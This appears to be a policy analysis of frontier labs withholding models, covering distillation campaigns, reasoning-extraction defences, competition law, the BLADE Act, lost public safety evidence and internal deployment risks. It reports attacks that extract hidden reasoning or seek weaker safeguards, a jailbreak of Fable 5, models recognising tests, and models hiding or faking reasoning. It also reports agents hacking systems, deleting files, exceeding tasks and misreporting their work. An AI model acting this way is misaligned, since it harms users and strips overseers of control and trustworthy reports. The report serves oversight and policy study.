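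A government could change the payoffs by fining any lab that releases. A fine above 2 removes the gain from releasing alone, but if the fine is below 3, a lab that expects the other to release still does better by releasing too. Only a fine above 3 makes withholding the better choice whatever the other lab does.

Amodei's proposed legislation would bind all frontier labs, but it is meant to make AI development safer, not to prevent copying. The US government's response to distillation has so far focused on the copiers. If that response worked well enough to raise the payoff of joint release from 4 to 6, the labs would have no reason to withhold their strongest models.

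### Zhipu's search for weaker safeguards

Anthropic's September report has the best real example. The example concerns safeguards on public models, but a rival that can't copy a withheld model has the same reason to try another company's.

Zhipu wanted to collect answers about cybersecurity before it released its GLM 5.3 model. Its researchers used public data on software flaws to write capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. After giving up on Fable, Zhipu used another American lab's leading model to solve the challenges and Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff switched expressly because they judged those two models' safeguards to be weaker.

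Anthropic's restrictions therefore protected Fable but did not stop the campaign. The campaign replaced Fable partly with an older Anthropic model that was still on sale. If a lab withholds its newest model, rivals can still copy any model it continues to sell.

This is a single case, and its only source is Anthropic, which wants other companies to strengthen their defences. Anthropic does not name the other lab and presumably cannot see everything Zhipu collected there. The switch may also have hurt Zhipu, since it had tried Fable first and probably expected better answers from it. Nobody outside Zhipu can tell how much better GLM 5.3 would have been with Fable's answers.

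### Why labs strengthen their own defences

In October Anthropic asked other American AI companies and cloud platforms to adopt defences like its own, arguing that patchy protection just moves copying to less protected services. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged losing API revenue, disrupting some honest users and spending a lot of engineering time on these defences. A competitor without them could keep that revenue and engineering time, and interrupt its customers less often.

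Labs still have a better reason to protect their models than to withhold them. A lab that hides its model's reasoning can keep selling the model while preventing rivals from copying what it does better than other models. OpenAI has also strengthened its defences, although no agreement required it to.

Attackers targeted OpenAI's models in the first week of July, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. They manipulated exchanges with the models so that the models reproduced reasoning OpenAI had meant to hide, without breaking its encryption.

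In November, OpenAI published results from its newer defences. On an internal test, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). A copier would need about 500 attempts for each success, up from about two.

Copiers can make thousands of attempts. Anthropic saw one lab send more than 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique, and then run a larger campaign with the techniques that worked. At a success rate of 0.2 percent, 12,000 attempts would produce about 24 successes, and a copier needs only one technique that keeps working until the developer notices it.

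OpenAI also trained student models on coding and defensive security work. Models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries, even after some reinforcement learning. The experiment on small models described earlier found little difference between the two. How much a lab gains by showing only summaries may therefore depend on the task and on how much further training the copier can do.

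O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden reasoning and need it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong. A competitor could win those customers by showing them the reasoning, and would then become the easiest target for copiers.

### Models that anyone can download

Even if every American lab closed its API, copiers could still learn from open-weight models. The closed labs would therefore protect only their lead over the best open-weight model.

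Leicht's estimate of six to nine months for followers is a rough guide to that lead. Just Security puts the average gap between Chinese and leading American models since 2023 at about seven months. Both figures describe companies that publish many of their models, but neither measures the best open-weight model of December 2026. The gap may be much larger for some skills than for others.

The strongest open-weight models come mostly from the companies that American labs accuse of copying. Moonshot can't learn anything new from its own model, Kimi, so open models mainly help weaker labs catch up with Moonshot. If American labs withheld all their new models, the open ones might also fall further behind. How far would depend on how much distillation contributes to them, which is disputed.

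Open models also give customers an alternative. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro when it released a preview in April, about a fourteenth of Fable 5's price. Cursor, the coding company that depends on other labs' models, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) reports that, according to a Cursor employee, the base model accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's total computing and Cursor's own training for the rest. A company that cannot buy a withheld model may also be able to build on an open one.

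Some American companies have good reasons to publish strong models. NVIDIA has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, which released Beam, an open-weight model for coding and agentic work, in October. Zhou points out that NVIDIA sells chips and benefits when more people run models of any kind. NVIDIA would gain little from an agreement that protects companies that make their money from APIs.

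### What competitors may agree on

In April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google started sharing information about copying attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The Forum's February brief encourages shared norms and better safeguards but does not commit any member to withhold a model.

Sharing information is useful because one proxy network often serves several copiers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool, and some of the accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If Anthropic passes on what it knows about such a network, OpenAI can look for the same operators among its own customers. Sharing may have helped labs notice copying, but it did not prevent the largest campaigns Anthropic has measured,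 which took place from May to July, after the sharing began.

An agreement between AI companies to withhold their strongest models could break competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally treat an agreement between competitors simply to limit output as illegal, without weighing its benefits. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to sell their newest models, their customers would have to keep paying for older ones, and a court could easily see that as a limit on output.

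The labs could argue that they were protecting national security or public safety, but the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price and argued that such competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. European Union law also bans agreements that limit production, but exempts some whose benefits reach consumers.

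A lab can decide on its own to withhold a model, even if it hopes others will follow. Publicly offering to withhold if competitors do the same is legally riskier, because the US Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to collude as unfair competition. Labs could therefore reach the repeated arrangement described above only by watching one another, which is harder than negotiating it. Shared technical standards for detecting copiers are usually safer, because each company can still sell what it likes.

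### The White House memo and the bills in Congress

In his memo of 23 April, Kratsios offered companies help against copying and promised to explore ways to hold foreign copiers accountable. He did not ask labs to withhold anything, and he promised to "support American industry in making frontier AI broadly accessible to users worldwide", as quoted by Fudan University. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise copying with other governments, according to a cable seen by Reuters.

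Trump administration officials threatened sanctions over distillation in July, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that technology could also solve the problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). By mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation, Zhou reports. American exporters need a licence to send controlled goods to organisations on that list. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested that the companies' own defences could make government action less urgent.

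The main Senate proposal is the US Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act. The Republican Bill Hagerty and the Democrat Andy Kim introduced it on 5 August with two other senators. It would work in stages:

1. Within 180 days, the Commerce Department would identify foreign organisations that had copied closed American models, and the proxy services that helped them. It could infer a copier's purpose from the volume, coordination or timing of its requests.
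2. Commerce would publish a list of the copiers and set up a confidential channel through which AI companies could voluntarily report attacks.
3. Within 210 days, Commerce would add the copiers, the proxy services and their majority-owned subsidiaries to the Entity List.
4. The President would have to freeze their property in the United States, but could waive this by certifying that a waiver served the national interest.

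A similar House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would leave more to the government's discretion. According to IAPS, a committee of officials would vote on each addition to the Entity List, and the President could choose whether to freeze property. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April.

Neither bill appears close to becoming law. The US Senate's last listed action on the BLADE Act was to refer it to the Banking Committee on the day it was introduced. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the House bill in mid-November. Both bills will lapse if they do not pass before the new Congress meets in January. The BLADE Act also has no exemption from competition law, so it would not let labs agree to withhold models.

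Zhipu's case gives reason to doubt that the Entity List would stop copying. The United States listed the company in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but Zhipu still ran its campaigns against Claude in June and July 2026. Just Security favours listing the copiers but acknowledges that they can rent American chips abroad, and that some listed Chinese companies have created new subsidiaries within weeks. It therefore recommends also stopping American cloud companies from renting the copiers computing power for training and sanctioning the proxy operators, with full blocking sanctions only if the copying continues.

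Beijing could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. According to Just Security, this is a greater danger than action against American AI labs, which sell little in China. The trade truce that expires on 10 January gives both governments another reason to hesitate.

Like China's Commerce Ministry, Fudan University accuses the United States of a double standard. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, for example, also learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. Both were academic projects that did not depend on thousands of false accounts, so they are a poor comparison for Alibaba's campaign. The accusation is stronger against the BLADE Act, which covers only foreign copiers. An American start-up that trained a model on Claude's answers, in breach of Anthropic's terms, would face no sanctions under the Act.

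Fudan's analysts also argue that distillation cannot explain Chinese labs' advances in model design, such as DeepSeek's more efficient ways of handling long texts. This is a fair reply to anyone who attributes all of China's progress to copying, but a lab that designs its own model can still train it on a rival's answers.

The analysts expect American restrictions to cause a short-term shortage of high-quality training data in China and then push its developers to innovate more. In predicting a shortage, they concede that American models' answers are valuable. Chinese labs collected more of Claude's answers than ever in the months after the article appeared in May, but most of the stronger defences came later, so it is too early to judge whether cutting off access will make these labs more independent.

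## What safety evidence is lost when the public cannot use a model

A lab that withholds its best model loses evidence about how that model behaves. Labs test their models before release, but after a public launch, millions of people use them in ways no tester planned. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that user reports, researchers' analysis and media coverage all provide information about a public model, regardless of what its developer discloses. These sources don't exist for a model used only inside the lab.

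### What outsiders add

People who work at an AI company mostly know how a language model works and use it for their jobs. The public includes children, people in a mental health crisis and people who believe whatever the model tells them.

Some problems also take a long time to develop. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a New York Times analysis of 300 hours of conversation between ChatGPT and a man who became convinced he had found a formula that could take down the internet. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation said the man appeared to be having a manic episode with psychotic features. A test that grades one reply, or even twenty, could easily miss a model that reinforces a delusion over hundreds of hours.

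Other users try to break the model, and they have no deadline. If 50 million people use a model each day and one in 10,000 spends an hour trying to get past its safeguards, that comes to 5,000 hours a day, about five times the length of the public bounty Anthropic ran before launching Fable 5. Most of these users are less skilled than professional testers, but together they try many more things.

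Outsiders can also publish without the company's approval. In 2026 an outside report revealed that OpenAI's agents had misbehaved on a wiki. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the case similar to ones it had already shared, and admitted that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. Without one, a company may leave out cases that others would want to know about.

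### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails in a proportion p of sessions. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

Suppose 5,000 employees each run 25 sessions a day with an internal model for 60 days. If none of those 7.5 million sessions fails, the failure rate is probably below 4 in 10 million. Over the same period, 50 million public users running one session a day each would produce 3 billion sessions, and if none failed, the rate would probably be below 1 in a billion.

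These bounds assume that the company notices every failure. If it notices only one in 100 failures in public use, the 3 billion sessions count as only 30 million, and the bound rises to 1 in 10 million. If it notices fewer than one in 400, the public record is weaker evidence than an internal record in which staff notice every failure.

The variety of sessions matters more than their number. Staff and internal agents mostly write code, so a clean internal record mainly shows that the model is safe for people who write code. Suppose one in 10,000 public sessions involves someone in a mental health crisis, but only three of the 7.5 million internal sessions do. The same number of public sessions would include about 750.

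| | Internal use | Public use |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in 60 days | 7.5 million | 3 billion |
| Upper bound on failure rate, if none fails | 4 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |
| Sessions with someone in crisis | 3 | 300,000 |
| Upper bound for those sessions, if none fails | 63 percent | 1 in 100,000 |

(With only three sessions the 3/n shortcut breaks down, so the 63 percent comes from the exact formula.)

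If the model gave dangerous advice in a fifth of crisis sessions, the company would have about an even chance of seeing no failures internally. After release, the model would fail 60,000 times in 60 days. That is 2 failures per 100,000 sessions, 50 times the upper bound estimated from internal use. Ten times as much internal coding would lower that bound tenfold without adding any people in crisis.

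Internal sessions may also be far from independent, since an agent can run the same kind of task thousands of times. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions in each group of similar sessions and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 1,000 and a correlation of 0.1, the 7.5 million sessions count as only about 74,000 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 4 in 100,000. Public sessions also resemble one another, but they come from many more people.

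### Failures found after release

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

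OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of them measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because a small trial with real users had gone well.

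The trial shows that testing with real users can miss a problem if the company measures the wrong thing. Users in the trial liked the model, as one would expect, since it flattered them. OpenAI recognised the problem only after two days of monitoring early use and feedback from the full launch. Outsiders added their own analysis. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour contradicted the company's published rules for its models. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions before and after the withdrawal and compared them.

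OpenAI took months to explain a stranger habit, ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin". After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that staff investigated the model's verbal tics and found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175 percent more often. When mentions of goblins rose again in GPT-5.4, staff found that the "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of those mentions. Goblins were mentioned about 78 times as often per response with that setting as without it. Staff traced the habit to a training reward that favoured creature metaphors, whose effects had spread to responses without the Nerdy setting.

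The goblins were harmless, but the same process could spread a harmful habit. Once employees knew about the goblins, they noticed them immediately in internal tests of GPT-5.5, so public use was most valuable for finding a problem nobody had thought to look for.

In June 2026, a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards became known within three days of the model's launch. Anthropic says an outside partner had tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques before the launch, and none got Fable to comply with a harmful single request about cyberattacks. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Their report led to the government order of 12 June.

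Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts ordinary coding more often. The case is weak evidence against keeping a model internal, because an internal model does not need safeguards against the public. It does suggest that a company that withholds a model for a year will still find holes in its safeguards when it releases the model.

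GPT-5.6 deleted some users' files soon after its general release on 9 July. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding tool Codex, said this mostly happened when users gave the model full access to their computers without a sandbox to limit what it could touch (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model tried to change the setting that tells programs where a user's home folder is, so that it pointed to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. OpenAI knew of only a handful of cases and promised more safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

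OpenAI had seen signs of this problem before the release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the strongest version, Sol, a score of 0.83 for avoiding overwriting data, down from 0.88 for GPT-5.5. During internal use, Sol also wiped files on three virtual machines that the user had not named. This internal evidence predicted the kind of failure, but users' reports revealed the exact combination of settings and mistakes that caused it.

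Tests can also stop a release. In September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). According to Pearl's *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026), the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI had seen both problems in GPT-5.6, so it knew to test for them.

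Outsiders also collect incidents involving many companies' models. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, kept by METR, which evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. A larger study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, *Scheming in the Wild*, found 698 incidents in more than 180,000 transcripts that people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026, according to OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*. People mostly share unusual conversations, so the resulting rate of 0.4 percent can't be applied to conversations in general. If a company keeps a model internal, the public has no transcripts of it to share.

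### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A company can recover some of this evidence by testing a withheld model on the public's conversations with an older one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations.

Suppose a shop owner discusses falling sales with the old model and then asks it to look up nearby rents. The researchers remove everything after that request and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about having used a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave, and the researchers compare it with the rate in real conversations after release.

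Some kinds of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. Where the two methods could be compared on these, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time, against 54 percent for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, many of whose failure rates had barely changed, the replays on average forecast the rates no better than assuming that nothing would change.

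The method would also have caught a new problem in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. But the researchers ran that check after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases of this behaviour per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between their test setup and the real product, which engineers can fix. They found the error only because OpenAI had released GPT-5.4, which provided public conversations to check the forecast against.

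Rare failures are still hard to catch. The researchers expected to detect new misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 3 in 100,000 conversations. With 50 million conversations a day, misbehaviour just below that rate would occur nearly 1,500 times. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million replays. The company could replay more of the risky conversations and adjust its estimates for the oversampling, but it would have to know which ones are risky.

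People would also ask a much stronger model to do new things, and old conversations do not contain those requests. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the method works after a big jump in capability, which is what makes a company want to withhold a model. The method works best for a company that has kept selling recent models and withholds only the next one. A company that withheld several generations in a row would learn less and less about the newest from its public conversations.

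OpenAI also replays its employees' coding work, using another model to simulate the files and websites an agent would have encountered. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it forecast that the model would more often do things a reasonable user would strongly object to, and it saw a similar increase in real internal use. OpenAI cautions that this is mainly evidence about internal risk, because customers use the model differently.

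For the next generation, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports about half as many serious flags as for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the 3/n rule, a behaviour that never appeared in those tasks could still occur as often as once in 18,000 tasks. In a correction six days after publication, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

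A company without enough real conversations could have another model play the user. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users write longer messages with fewer mistakes than real users and praise the chatbot much more. They are also easier for a chatbot to deal with, so tests with them may overstate how well it would handle real users. A simulator trained on real people's messages behaved more like real users, but the company would still need to obtain those messages.

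### What private testers can see

A company can also invite selected outsiders to test a withheld model. The table gives typical terms, though contracts vary.

| Source of evidence | What testers can examine | Time available | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private testing firms | The unreleased model, sometimes with safeguards lowered | Usually a short period before launch | Depends on the contract |
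| Bug bounties | The protected model, for one kind of failure | Days or weeks, or as long as the model is on sale | Usually the company decides first |
| Government institutes | The model and its safeguards | Up to 30 days under the voluntary US scheme | The government, within any agreement with the company |
| Approved researchers | Whatever the company allows | As long as it allows | Depends on the terms of access |
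| The public | The product, without most internal details | As long as it is on sale | Anyone |

Private testers can examine things the public never sees. Cybersecurity testers sometimes get a version with lowered safeguards so that they can measure what the model is able to do. OpenAI (2026) explained in August that those results do not show how the public version ordinarily behaves. Such tests also carry risks, and two of OpenAI's testing partners had incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the test's intended boundaries.

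Bounties attract people with unusual skills, but they find only the kinds of problem the company pays for. After the June suspension, Anthropic set up a programme on HackerOne, a bounty platform, for reporting ways to get past Fable's cyber safeguards. Someone who noticed that Fable encouraged delusions would need another way to report it. The programme also depends on Fable being on sale, because with a fully internal model the company would have to choose the participants and give them access.

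Government institutes are more independent, and some of their staff can use secret information about threats. But they often have little time. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, had only what Anthropic called a "brief initial testing window" before Fable went on sale. Anthropic has since promised the US government earlier access, computing power for testing, and staff to help. It also reported that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had found Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong. Such a finding is more useful when the institute itself publishes its methods and results so that others can check them.

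Researcher access could replace more of what is lost if researchers are free to choose their own questions and publish the answers. They would not need the company's private conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. These estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts using recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

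Outsiders seldom see a model's hidden reasoning, which the graders used to detect deception. Without it, the average forecast error for deception failures rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance. A company worried about copying could therefore let researchers run 100,000 WildChat conversations through a withheld model without showing them its reasoning. At 2,000 tokens per answer, they would receive 200 million tokens, or 1 percent of the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3. The company would give away little, and outsiders could publish an independent forecast.

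### The case for keeping the model private

The main objection to relying on public use is that people can be harmed by the failures it reveals. A failure that occurs once in 10 million sessions has about a 53 percent chance of appearing at least once in the 7.5 million internal sessions, and would appear about 300 times in the 3 billion public ones. That matters little if the failure is a silly metaphor. If it deletes files, about 300 people lose their work, and if it helps someone make a biological weapon, even one case is unacceptable.

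A limited release reduces the harm. If 1 percent of the public used the model for the same 60 days, the failure would occur about three times, and the company would have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once if it noticed every case. It could then stop the release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but some users would already have been harmed. A company should not test for catastrophic misuse this way. It needs private tests designed to provoke the failure, which can also reveal failures too rare to appear in ordinary use.

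A company may also learn little about the version it uses internally from evidence about a public model. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use internal versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models designed to comply with any request. Some internal systems can also change the company's code or start training runs. Millions of safe conversations about harmless everyday requests are poor evidence of how an agent with that access will behave. Internal use provides better evidence, and it can also help the public. For example, OpenAI based the system that watches for misbehaviour in customers' use of Astra on the one it had built for its own staff.

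How much safety evidence a company loses therefore depends on how it withholds the model. Fable has the same weights as Mythos, so public use of Fable reveals a lot about Mythos, except in the blocked subjects. Public use of a small student model may reveal less about the larger teacher model that trained it, because the two may behave quite differently. If only vetted security teams can use a model, they will find flaws in its cyber work, but they will rarely ask it for emotional support, such as after a divorce, so they may miss flaws there.

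The strongest reason to value real use is that models can often recognise a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations. It often recognised the tests from clues such as exam-style questions. Replayed conversations looked nearly as real to it as the originals.

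Good test results are harder to trust when a model recognises that it is being tested, although this doesn't prove that the model behaves differently during tests. Apollo Research, a testing organisation with early access to GPT-6 Astra, concluded that the model's awareness of being tested made the test results less informative, according to Transformer.

This problem is not always a reason to release a model publicly, because employees' everyday work with an internal model is also real use. And a model that would undermine its developer if given the chance might still behave well with the public, since few customers can give it access to anything as valuable as the developer's own code and training systems.

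## Who oversees a model that only its developer uses

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from what its developer intended, is more likely to cause a catastrophe through Anthropic's own use than through customers' use. Keeping a model internal therefore leaves the more dangerous use in place while removing the use that outsiders can watch.

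### What a model can do inside a lab

Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to speed up the program that trains the lab's next model. The agent writes a faster version, tests it and adds it to the lab's shared code. If a customer's agent made a mistake while doing the same job on a shop's accounting software, it would harm one business. But if the lab's agent makes a mistake in the code that scores the next model's answers, that model may learn the wrong behavior and carry it into its own work on later models.

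In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues sort an internal agent's permissions into access (reading code and using computing power), write (creating new code or data) and execute (putting its work into effect). At the time, good practice was for a human engineer to approve AI-written code before it took effect, but they expected AI to start producing code faster than people could comfortably review it.

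Employees can also change an internal model's behaviour in ways that customers usually can't. Kwon and Casper mention rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before each request) and connecting several AI systems so that one directs the others. A dishonest employee could rewrite the prompt so that an agent serves the employee's interests instead of the company's.

Labs have less reason to restrict models that only their staff use than models they release. Safeguards often make a model less capable, and a failure that stays inside the company doesn't lose it customers. Checks before internal use can also be short. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test Claude Mythos Preview's alignment before staff started using it widely.

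These risks exist whether or not a lab also sells the model. Charnock and colleagues therefore count a model as internally deployed if it does tasks that shape the developer's research or core infrastructure, even if customers can buy it. However, a lab that withholds a model to stop copying may run it for longer and with fewer outsiders watching.

### The warning in *AI Behind Closed Doors*

Stix and colleagues, most of them at the testing organisation Apollo Research, warned in April 2025 that labs might increasingly cut outside access to their best models for competitive gain. They gave two reasons. A lab that can automate its own researchers' work may earn more by using a model than by selling it. And if the first company to build AI that matches people at most tasks will take most of the market, a lab gains by keeping its best models, and news of them, from competitors.

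Stix and colleagues had little evidence at the time. OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and had held back its Voice Engine for over a year. They acknowledge that OpenAI used the Voice Engine delay for safety research, so that example provides little evidence about competition.

The prediction has only partly come true. Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models much stronger than anything they sell, but they and Google still compete to sell very strong ones. The restricted releases of 2026 also had more to do with cyberattacks and government requests than with getting ahead of rivals.

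The paper describes two dangers. In the first, people lose control of a scheming model, one that secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. The model does good work at first, so staff give it more computing power and freedom. It could then weaken the monitoring, sabotage safety research or pass its goals on to the models it helps train. The lab might not notice until it was too late to revoke its access.

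Faster research would make this harder to prevent. Stix and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year. Suppose AI researchers raise that factor to 9. After t years the total improvement is

9^t = 3^(2t)

so the lab makes a year's progress in six months. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, though in calendar time the lab moves twice as fast. A safety report every three months would then have to cover what used to be six months of progress. The calculation assumes that the lab has enough chips to test all the new ideas, which may not be true.

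The second danger is that a company, or a few people inside it, gains power that nobody can check. A coup normally needs many helpers, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. An executive with sole use of a very capable model would need far fewer. Outsiders have so far been able to see a lab's growth in its new data centres, but they would not have that sign if progress came from better software. The paper presents this as a scenario and does not estimate its probability. The scenario requires much stronger AI than existed in 2025. A company that used its best models only for itself would also lose revenue, which outsiders might notice.

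Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test a model for scheming before staff start using it, and give access only to people who need it. One internal board would decide on each internal deployment, and a separate team would monitor the model's use. Companies would still mainly supervise themselves, but they would share test results and safety measures with selected government agencies, perhaps in return for energy and help with security.

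### Incidents in 2026

Several models broke into real computer systems or took other unauthorised actions in 2026. Not all of them were unreleased.

| Model | What happened | Was it unreleased? | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent | Hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July | Yes | The same month |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained unauthorised access to a real third-party system in January | Yes, Opus 4.6 came out in February | Anthropic found it in August and published it by 9 September |
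| Claude Mythos 5 | Took actions that affected real people and organisations during a British government test | No, vetted customers had it by the time of the report | 4 August |

Mills lists an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models that anyone can download, among the incidents that unreleased models caused. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) describes an agent that was still in testing and says the attack took officials by surprise. On 18 August OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

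The January incident took much longer to become known. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, all in tests built by one outside partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the tests, so even a Claude model already on sale would have been tested in a form that ordinary customers could not buy.

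Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found these, including the January case, in August while collecting material to share with METR, the outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, but found no further cases of similar severity.

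METR's involvement therefore led, at least indirectly, to the discovery of an incident that Anthropic had missed for seven months. The wider search is reassuring, but it relied on Claude to review Claude's behaviour, so it may have missed some cases if the reviewing model classifies the same conduct as acceptable.

The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately allowed internet access, its standard practice at the time. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own report, so the public did not have to rely on Anthropic to disclose the incident. If the model had been strictly internal, there might have been no outside tester to report it.

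Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. The company had earlier given Congress a milder account, according to criticism by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, summarised in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In a letter that it later walked back, Anthropic blamed the configuration error and said the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals. An overseer who had only the letter would not have learned about the faults in the models.

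All these incidents happened during tests, and most had outside victims who could have complained. Mistakes in everyday internal work may have no outside victims. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several that Anthropic disclosed in August. In one case, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, Anthropic trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production training run. It had also let its grading systems see much of the models' reasoning, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good and hide the rest. Outsiders know about these lapses because Anthropic chose to publish them.

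### Should labs stop releasing their best models?

By November some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale, and that in internal tests the models had become difficult or impossible to contain. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

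They worried mainly about control and little about copying. During reinforcement learning, a capable model can learn to cheat on its tests, including by getting around safety measures. Staff used to catch this by reading the model's reasoning. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version to satisfy the people checking it. Some employees feared that executives would put profits before safety.

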